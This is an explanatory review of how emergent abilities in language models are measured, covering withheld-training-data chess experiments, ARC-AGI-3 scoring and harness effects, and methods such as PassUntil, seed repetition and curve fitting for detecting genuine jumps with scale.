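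Nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers studied the finished network, worked out its method, and then looked for signs of that method in copies saved earlier in training. Someone trying to forecast a new skill wouldn't know which signs to look for.

### Escaping check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied what happens when developers withhold the training data for one skill. Their main example is escaping check. In about 7% of positions, a player's king is under attack and the player has to deal with the attack at once. Marosi and Antal trained models on games from the chess site Lichess but removed some or all of these positions from the training loss. The models still read the replies to check, but got no feedback on predicting them.

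Their score for the skill, which they call competence, uses the model's probabilities directly:

competence = P(legal moves) / (P(legal moves) + P(moves that leave the king unsafe))

A model that puts 0.30 on legal escapes, 0.10 on unsafe moves and 0.60 on nonsense scores 0.75. Leaving out the nonsense separates escaping check from knowing how the pieces move. For most comparisons, they convert competence to log-odds:

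log-odds = ln(competence / (1 − competence))

The log-odds of competence, measured in logits, are 0 at a competence of 0.5, 1.1 at 0.75, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Log-odds have no ceiling, so progress from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't look small merely because competence is near its maximum.

Marosi and Antal compared models at equal background loss, the average prediction error on positions outside the withheld set. Otherwise, a larger or longer-trained model might look better at escaping check just because it had learned more chess overall. At equal background loss, a difference in competence reflects the missing feedback. As a control, they removed the same share of positions at random instead, which caused no delay.

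The chess models ranged from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. Models that got feedback on only 10% of the check positions reached a given competence later, when their background loss was 0.29 to 0.49 lower. This difference in loss hardly depended on model size, changing by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

Competence also followed background loss rather than model size. Curves fitted to small models predicted competence in 98 other runs, many of them with larger models, on 21 skills from chess, Othello, web text and other domains, with a median error of 0.031 logits. These predictions require the larger model's background loss, but scaling laws predict overall loss well. Performance on these skills in larger models can therefore be predicted from smaller ones, so the skills do not meet Wei's definition of emergence.

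### What a floor score can hide

Models that never got feedback on check made many illegal moves. One with 64 million parameters had not learned that it had to get out of check. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Yet it had learned to rank the legal replies. When there were at least two, the one it rated most likely was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

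A stricter experiment used models trained only on games in which no check occurs. Each test used a pair of positions and two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. Models with 9.7, 24, 64 and 163 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions in 65%, 70%, 75% and 78% of pairs, respectively. A ranking that ignored the board would score zero, and fully trained models scored 93% to 97%. The improvement with size looks gradual, though there was only one run at each size.

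To measure how close a model was to acquiring the skill, Marosi and Antal restored the missing feedback at different points in training. They counted the tokens it took for the probability of legal escapes to reach 0.6, as a percentage of what a model of the same size needs from scratch:

| Model | Tokens read before feedback returned | Background loss | Probability of legal escapes | Tokens needed, compared with training from scratch |
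| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.7 million | 145 million | 2.04 | 0.31 | 10.6% |
| 9.7 million | 619 million | 1.83 | 0.37 | 0.79% |
| 64 million | 97 million | 2.21 | 0.28 | 10.9% |
| 64 million | 193 million | 1.88 | 0.36 | 0.90% |
| 64 million | 644 million | 1.62 | 0.44 | 0.25% |

The probabilities are averages over two models of each size. For the smaller models, the score rose by only 0.06 while the training needed to learn the skill fell 13-fold. The percentages leave out 50 preparatory steps that rebuilt the training software's internal state. With those steps included, the percentages for the most advanced copies were 3.1% to 7.5%, still a large reduction.

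As a control, the researchers replaced the correct replies with other moves according to a fixed scheme. Models trained from scratch learned this false rule about as easily as the real one, but the saved models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the real one. Earlier training had therefore taught the saved models something about escaping check, and hadn't merely made them faster learners.

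Of the restarts in chess and other domains, 207 began from models that scored near the floor. Marosi and Antal paired these models within each domain and tested how well different measures predicted which one would learn the skill with less data. The model's own score ranked 53% of the pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Background loss ranked 77% correctly, and logit distance ranked 85% correctly. Logit distance is the gap in log-odds between the target level and the level of a comparison model that had received the feedback from the start, at the same background loss.

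The score did poorly partly because "near the floor" meant the lowest tenth of the range between the usual score without feedback and the target, which left these scores little room to differ. Logit distance requires training a comparison model on the withheld data, so it isn't a more sensitive measure of the original model alone. Background loss is much easier to obtain and accounts for most of the improvement over the score.

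A score at the floor therefore shows that a model fails the test as given, but not how far it is from passing. One example involves SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text and uses matching digits to close rings of atoms. A model trained without feedback on the closing digit gave the right one a probability of 0.0004. Two training updates after the feedback returned, that probability was 0.36. Before those updates, the model would almost never have closed a ring, so it would be misleading to say it had the skill. But a developer who withheld dangerous material from training and concluded that the skill was absent would overestimate how much work it would take to restore it.

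### Human games and random games

A score near the top of its range can also hide differences. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move. The position consists of the 64 squares and 11 other items, such as whose turn it is, and an answer counts only if all 75 are right. They tested a transformer and three recurrent networks, each at four sizes from about 3 to 43 million parameters. Recurrent networks carry forward a running summary instead of looking back over the whole game.

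At about 18 million parameters, all four designs got more than 99.8% of positions right in human games. In games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human games, they got between 92.5% and 98.1% right. The largest versions scored at least 99.95% on human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% on random ones. Human games contain many familiar openings and arrangements of pieces, so a network can do well on them without fully learning how each move changes the board.

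Random games kept at their original, longer lengths were even harder. Gated DeltaNet, one of the recurrent designs, fell from 98.7% on the shortened games to 61.2% on the full-length ones. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies that drop. If errors on the 75 items were independent, the two scores would correspond to per-item accuracies of 99.98% and 99.35%.

The size at which a network seems to track the board reliably therefore depends on both the test and the network's design. At 3 and 8 million parameters, the transformer did much worse than the recurrent networks, but by 18 million it had caught up on human games. These networks were trained with the correct board throughout, so the results show how large a network needs to be when it is taught the board directly, not whether a model trained only to predict moves would learn to track it.

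### Jumps during training and jumps with scale

Some skills change abruptly within a single training run, even under a graded score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives learning from context as an example. Researchers measured how much a model benefited from extra text by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. The benefit grew sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. In the same period, the networks formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When the researchers changed the networks' design to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier.

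Many such changes may be hidden in the overall loss, as Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue. To separate skills learned at different times, the researchers treat each training update as a movement in many directions at once and estimate how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on a single example:

contribution of a direction ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved

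The method adds a correction for curvature, then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by ordinary loss separated the digit positions. This method also identified the skill of carrying.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where improvement speeds up most, but even a gentle curve has such a point.

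*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) offers weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time and saw abrupt changes in its vocabulary that didn't appear in the loss. They think the mirage argument doesn't apply to their measures because the measures are continuous. But one measure counts correctly spelled words, and a single wrong letter makes the whole word wrong, just as a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

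Chess skill develops in stages. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) followed a model that first learned to find one legal move on familiar kinds of board, then on unfamiliar ones, and only later learned to identify all the legal moves. Most of the change came early in training, after which accuracy slowly approached 100%. When such a model "learns the rules" therefore depends on which stage the test measures.

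A jump during training doesn't by itself show that a skill jumps with scale. A training curve follows one model over time, while a scale curve compares different models at the end of their training. Suppose that a skill switches on when a model's loss falls to 2.0, whatever its size:

| Parameters | Loss after short training | Has the skill? | Loss after long training | Has the skill? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
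| 10 million | 2.3 | No | 1.95 | Yes |
| 100 million | 2.1 | No | 1.8 | Yes |
| 1 billion | 1.9 | Yes | 1.6 | Yes |

After short training, the skill seems to emerge at a billion parameters. After long training, all three models have it and performance no longer varies with size, even though each model made the same jump during training. To link a jump during training to a jump with scale, researchers would have to show that training ended before the jump in the smaller models and after it in the larger ones.

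A skill could also jump with scale because smaller models lack the capacity for it, however long they train. No single training run can reveal this, but comparing models of different sizes at the same loss can. Marosi and Antal made this comparison for escaping check across a 300-fold range of model sizes and found that size itself made almost no difference.

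## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The chess and Othello networks learned from large collections of games. In ARC-AGI-3, a model is given a game it has never seen, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, launched the test in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best models scored under 1% at the time, and in November one scored 100%. The scoring rule and the software that connects models to the games both contributed a lot to this apparently sudden jump.

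### Learning a game by playing it

On each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes between turns, so speed doesn't matter. There are 135 games, 25 of them public, and each is a series of levels that build on one another. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game stayed in the set only if at least two of them finished every level.

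In the public game ls20, the player has three lives to solve a puzzle about combinations of keys. The designers mapped the possible states of its first level and calculated that random actions would win it once in 355 attempts. First levels are tutorials and are meant to be easy. For levels in general, the designers wanted random play to win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so the success rate expected from chance is close to zero.

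OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, an arcade game with a ball and a wall of bricks, and scored 0%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a different failure in cd82, a game where the player rotates a container and dips it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth action, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan and also scored 0%.

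### How the score treats gradual improvement

The score depends on how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it needs. If a typical person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores 0. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on:

game score = Σ(level number × level score) / Σ(level number)

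A model's score on a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. The final result is the average score over all games. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

Counting actions penalises brute force. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the simpler rule used in a 2025 preview contest, which ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The winner finished 18 levels with a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen, which is closer to efficient search than to understanding a game.

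A hypothetical game shows how the new rule affects steady progress. The game has six levels, and a person needs 20 actions for each. Six hypothetical models improve in equal steps, each finishing one more level than the one before and needing 16 fewer actions per level.

| Levels finished | Actions per finished level | Score for each finished level | Game score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4% | 0.2% |
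| 2 | 84 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 68 | 9% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 52 | 15% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 36 | 31% | 22% |
| 6 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The first step adds less than one point and the last adds 78. Most of this steepening comes from squaring, because a model that halves its actions quadruples its level score. If all six models played at human pace, the level weights alone would give 5%, 14%, 29%, 48%, 71% and 100%, a much gentler curve. Like BLEU, the rule gives partial credit but can still make smooth improvement look like a jump.

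In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out the mechanics. When that happens, the squared term has little effect, and the score depends mainly on which levels the model finishes.

Weaker models don't seem to fit that description. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ar25 and scored 0.15% on the game. Finishing that level at human pace would have earned it 4.8% in a six-level game and 1.8% even in a ten-level one, so it must have used roughly three to six times as many actions as a person. It then discovered the second level's new mechanic but earned no points for that.

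A model can also finish a level without understanding the game. In another game, ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what a click does, and that theory didn't work on the next level.

A perfect score also requires better play than the human average. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A perfect score was even harder to reach at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize then changed the baseline to the median of those who finished the level (the slower of the middle two if an even number finished). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the original baseline, a single unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score.

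### From under 1% to 79% on the standard setup

Claude Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.5%. By 1 June the record was 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The record then rose quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported 7.8% for the largest of three new models, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. Claude Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The standard-setup scores for the two November models come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

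The last column below converts each score into levels, assuming every game has six levels and the model gets equally far in all of them at human pace.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score, standard setup | Equivalent levels per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 3.1 |
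| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 4.6 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 5.3 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 5.0 |

Progress looks more even when measured in levels instead of points, but it is still fast. The figure rose from a third of a level to more than four and a half in three months.

The conversion is only an illustration, because a model might instead finish some games completely and make no progress in others. Its score would then be the share of games it finished, and the level weights would exaggerate nothing. Low scores are the most ambiguous. A score of 0.5% could mean that a model finished the first level at human pace in one game out of ten, or that it finished nearly two levels in every game using the maximum number of actions, which would be a very different starting point for a jump.

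### The same model in two setups

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% in November, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference from its standard score comes from the harness, the software that passes the model each new screen and controls what information it can retain.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth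 as much output. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
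| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Scores rise steeply with reasoning effort in the standard setup but stay flat in the adapted one, because they are already near the ceiling. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapted setup than with maximum effort in the standard one.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that a future general intelligence should manage with notes it chooses to keep, and it now reports scores from both setups. Comparing scores from different setups makes the rise look steeper than it was. TNW reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used two different setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. Readers could make the same mistake with the table in ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per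 model, apparently from that model's best setup, such as 97.72% for Fable 5.2.

More elaborate harnesses can raise scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this reached 99% on the public games. That score can't be compared directly with the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 scored on its own, because the lower figure comes from harder private games and the higher one includes reruns with the stronger Fable 5 of games on which Opus 4.8 did badly.

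A harness can also help with some games and not others. With one built at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model evidently had much of what the first game required. It is unknown whether it lacked something the second game required or only needed the right harness.

### Release dates are not sizes

Testing whether an ability emerges with scale requires models of different sizes that are otherwise similar. The companies that have traded the ARC-AGI-3 record don't disclose the sizes of their models, which also differ in training data, reinforcement learning and how much they compute before each move. The trend by release date holds only for the record-holders. Among models released in October 2026, ARC Prize lists scores from 0.17%, for Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, to 97.46%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

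OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family comes closest to a comparison by size. On the standard setup, Luna scored 0.18%, Terra 0.8% and Sol 7.78%. OpenAI calls them three model sizes but doesn't give the sizes or say whether it trained them the same way. On a graph, the scores would look like a sudden jump, with Luna and Terra near zero and Sol well above them. But steady improvement could produce similar scores. They are close to the first, second and fourth rows of the table of imaginary models, which improve in even steps. Luna may also have learned nothing about most of the games, since finishing the first level of two games at human pace is enough for 0.17% in a set of 55.

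Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gives another reason not to attribute the rise to model size. His system uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card, and keeps confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

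Most of the missing measurements would be simple to report. Testers could run several sizes of one open model family in the same harness, with the same limit on reasoning, and publish the levels finished in each game and the actions taken on each level over repeated runs. If the number of levels finished rose steadily with model size while the official score stayed near zero, the jump would be a product of the scoring rule.

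Models that can't finish a first level need a finer measure. Testers could stop a game partway, ask the model what the next action will do, and compare its answer with what happens. Opus 4.7 would probably have earned some credit for its predictions about the container in cd82. Testers should score only the cells that change, so that a model doesn't get credit for knowing the game when it is just in the habit of predicting that little will change.

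### ARC-AGI-2 and a game kept secret

The foundation's earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, is not interactive. A model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The ability appears at different times on the two ARC tests, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

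An answer counts as correct only if every cell of the output is right. But a model that misreads a rule usually gets many cells wrong at once, so the compounding of separate small errors probably explains little of the rise. Scoring by the share of correct cells would be a poor alternative, since a model can get most of them right by copying the input. Many puzzles combine several rules, so giving credit for each rule, as in the digit matrices, would be more useful.

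Model size is also a poor explanation for the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. An NVIDIA team won the 2025 competition with 24%, eight times o3's score, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. They trained it on artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers have also trained their models on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

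Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) guards against such preparation by keeping the game secret. It has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with one best move, and Epoch AI scores them in the same way as its chess puzzles. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, it tests whether a model can choose the best move, not whether it can discover the rules through play.

The secrecy makes emergence harder to study. Epoch AI publishes no prompts, positions or transcripts, so outsiders can't count the legal moves and calculate what random play would score. Without that figure, they can't tell whether a small model is performing at chance. They would also need the transcripts to re-score its answers by how good each move was. Epoch AI could publish the chance level and average move quality for each model without naming the game.

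## How to design a test that could show a real jump

Hardly any of the abilities covered so far has been tested with a graded score, enough questions, closely spaced model sizes and repeated training runs in a single test. Researchers could build such a test with existing methods. The order of the work matters because each choice depends on earlier ones. For example, the number of questions depends on the metric and on the score expected from guessing.

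### Fixing the task, the metric and the chance level

Researchers should choose a metric and record it in writing before seeing the results, because afterwards they can often find one metric that shows a jump and another that doesn't. The same document should specify the prompt, the method for selecting each word of the model's output, how unusable answers are handled, and how large a rise will count as a jump.

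The chance level needs particular care because it can be above zero even for school maths problems, where the answer could be any number. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% of the test questions right. The smallest LaMDA also scored 2.6% when it answered directly, and the two smallest GPT-3 models scored slightly less.

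Individual questions can also have their own chance levels. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a task where models name a film from a row of emoji, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the title. Some titles are common words, such as "It", and small models got these right by accident about as often as large ones. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of their 50 questions for this reason.

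A poor definition of the jump can also give the wrong date for it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) first dated an ability to the point where a model reached half of its own highest score. In one model, a single outlier late in training raised the highest score and moved the date. Howe switched to a fixed threshold that a model had to pass twice in a row.

### Choosing a graded score

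A graded score should improve only when the ability being tested improves. The colour distances in the grid-world study did not meet this standard, because they fell when models learned to answer with any colour, right or wrong. Scoring the probability of the right option as a share of the total probability of the listed options avoids this problem, as does the log-odds measure used for escaping check in chess. For long tasks, the equivalent is to give the model the correct earlier steps and score the next one.

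The score also has to track success at the task, which average loss can fail to do. Suppose an answer has 40 digits, and a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 in 39 places and 0.01 in the other. Its average loss is about 0.125. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.88 in every place has about the same average loss. If both models always write the most probable digit, only the second gets the answer right.

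In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues take the highest loss on any token in each answer, then average these values over questions. This score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, like any loss, but one badly predicted digit gives an answer a high loss even if the model predicts the other digits well.

### How many attempts are enough

If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that n attempts include at least one success is

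1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's probability p of answering correctly is 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. For small p, the number of attempts needed is about 3 divided by p. A test with only 100 questions would record no correct answers from this model about nine times out of ten.

A single success only shows that the rate isn't zero. Other aims take more attempts:

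| Aim | Attempts needed |
| --- | --- |
| See one success at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Measure that rate with a standard error of 20% of its value | 25,000 |
| Tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 for each model |
| Tell 26% from a chance level of 25% | 14,800 |

The last two rows assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. The last row shows why multiple-choice tests are so insensitive near chance. MMLU, with 14,042 questions, is only just large enough to detect a model that scores one percentage point above guessing.

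More attempts at each question can't substitute for more questions. A thousand attempts at each of 20 questions measure a model's accuracy on those 20 very precisely, but give little information about its accuracy on others of the same kind.

### Sampling until something works

Testers can sometimes read the probability of a right answer straight from the model. This doesn't work for a task such as programming, where countless different programs are correct. Hu and colleagues therefore devised PassUntil, which keeps drawing answers from the model until one passes. If it takes K attempts to get r successes, the estimated success rate is

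PU = r / K

They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 to 100,000 attempts, depending on the task. An easy question takes a few attempts and a hard one takes thousands, so most of the attempts are spent on hard questions.

They trained two series of models, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. The smallest models, which ordinary tests would score at zero, had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. If each token's loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with the same exponent for every token, the success rate should follow

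PU = exp(−cN^−α)

That is a straight line on a graph of log(−log PU) against log N. Hu and colleagues fitted it to the six smaller models in each series and forecast the largest model's result. They made one forecast from the average over all questions and another by fitting each question separately, also using the loss on reference answers for the hardest ones.

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
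| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, where a program must pass every check. In the best-known result, in the first row, the forecast by question was off by only 0.05% of the true value. That must be partly luck, since the same method was off by 3%, 2% and 19% in the other rows. The forecasts also didn't reach very far, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next and took about 2.5 times as much compute.

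Stopping at the first success also biases the estimated success rate upward, because an early lucky hit produces a very high estimate and nothing balances it. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average of 1/K is almost seven times too high. At a true rate of one half, it is only 1.4 times too high. The bias therefore inflates weak models' scores most and could make a sharp rise look gentler. With r = 2, testers can remove it by using 1/(K − 1) instead of 2/K. The bias may not have affected all of Hu and colleagues' results, because the success rates they report for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed number of attempts.

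PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guesses among four options succeeds about once in four attempts, so a success doesn't show skill. More attempts would measure the model's probability of choosing the right letter more exactly, but testers can read that probability directly, and they would still have difficulty telling a little skill from none.

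### Spacing the model sizes

A test can't locate a jump more precisely than the gap between two neighbouring model sizes. Nine sizes between 1 and 100 billion parameters, each 1.8 times the last, would be a large improvement on most of the families in the 2022 survey. Hu and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, which makes training compute grow with the square of the size, so the eight smaller models together would need only 46% as much compute as the largest.

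The models should differ as little as possible in anything other than scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can shift scores substantially even when pre-training compute stays the same.

Saved checkpoints can fill the gaps with little extra compute if the horizontal axis is pre-training loss, as in Du and colleagues' work. Snell and colleagues found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about the same at equal loss, even after further training on the task. But checkpoints from one run share the same random start, so they can't replace separate training runs.

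### Training runs that differ only in chance

Before training, a program fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the training data. A number called the seed determines both. Researchers usually train one model per size and assume that another seed would have given much the same result.

Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption by training small transformers from 200 seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers scored the worst token's loss instead of exact match, so the scoring rule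 didn't create them.

An invented example shows what this does to an ordinary graph. Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of successes rises evenly with size:

| Model size | Successful runs | Average score | One possible single run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
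| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises in a straight line, although no model scores anywhere near 47.5%. With one run per size, there is a 57% chance of a graph like the last column, with a single clean jump from 5% to 90% at any of four places. Most of the other graphs go up and down.

An average can also show a pattern that no group of runs follows. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, counting from one number to another, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The runs that scored at least 50% improved steadily, and the average dipped because the share of runs reaching that score fell and then recovered.

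They repeated the experiment on MMLU using less compute. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models again on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model always scored around 25% or higher. The loss also split into groups, and a statistical test found less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a split if there were really only one group.

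This is weaker evidence about knowledge than it looks. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a model that scores near zero on a four-option test isn't giving a valid letter. The split largely reflects whether a model relearned the format, and format affects the loss on the right letter too. The runs also shared most of their original training.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used models trained separately from the start, with ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two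 checkpoints. The jump appeared in a graded score, but the checkpoints were up to 1,000 training steps apart and the main results for each task came from a single prompt.

GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM have only one published model at each size. A jump in one of these families may be real for those models but still be weak evidence of the size at which the ability becomes possible, because training with another random seed might have moved the jump one or two sizes in either direction.

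The formula for counting attempts also gives the number of training runs needed. If 10% of runs succeed at some model size, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If half succeed, five runs are enough. Most researchers can't repeat the largest models that often, but they can repeat the smaller ones and see how much the results vary.

Repeated runs can also reveal a discontinuity that single runs would place at the wrong network size. In the addition task, the change from no successful runs to some came abruptly when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads (units that draw information from earlier tokens) per layer. Success became the most common result only in larger networks. In the counting task, one-layer networks of every width tested failed on longer sequences, although they were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on. This is good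 evidence that the skill requires a minimum size, but depth can't increase by less than one layer, so nobody can check what happens in between.

### Comparing a smooth curve with a broken one

Most published graphs leave the reader to judge by eye whether a rise is sudden. A better method is to fit competing curves and see which one the results support. With x as the logarithm of model size and y as a graded score without a ceiling, such as log-odds, the simplest candidates are:

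```
smooth:  y = a + b·x
bend:    y = a + b·x + c·max(x − x₀, 0)
jump:    y = a + b·x + d   (d only when x > x₀)
```

The second curve bends at x₀, where its slope changes. The third changes height there, so it is the only one with a discontinuity. Du and colleagues' threshold on MMLU is a bend, and the curve that Snell and colleagues fit to their results also bends.

Hu and colleagues found another departure from smooth scaling, which they call accelerated emergence. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, such as rewriting dates in an odd format, the line on their log-log graph curved because improvement sped up with model size. They proved that combining several reasoning steps that each follow the straight-line law can't produce this acceleration, because the hardest step eventually limits overall performance and improvement slows down. It could arise if a model has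 two ways to solve a task and the better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on that idea fitted the results more closely, but it had twice as many adjustable numbers and at most seven models to fit. Each task also had only 20 questions.

A broken curve always fits at least as well as a smooth curve that is a special case of it, because the broken curve has more free parameters. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments to a training curve and takes the first join as the moment of emergence. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) runs standard change-point software on a graded measure of grammar, the gap in loss between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Both methods are sensible ways to date a change already known to be abrupt, but the three-segment fit can't show that a change was abrupt, because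 it produces a first join even when the curve is perfectly smooth.

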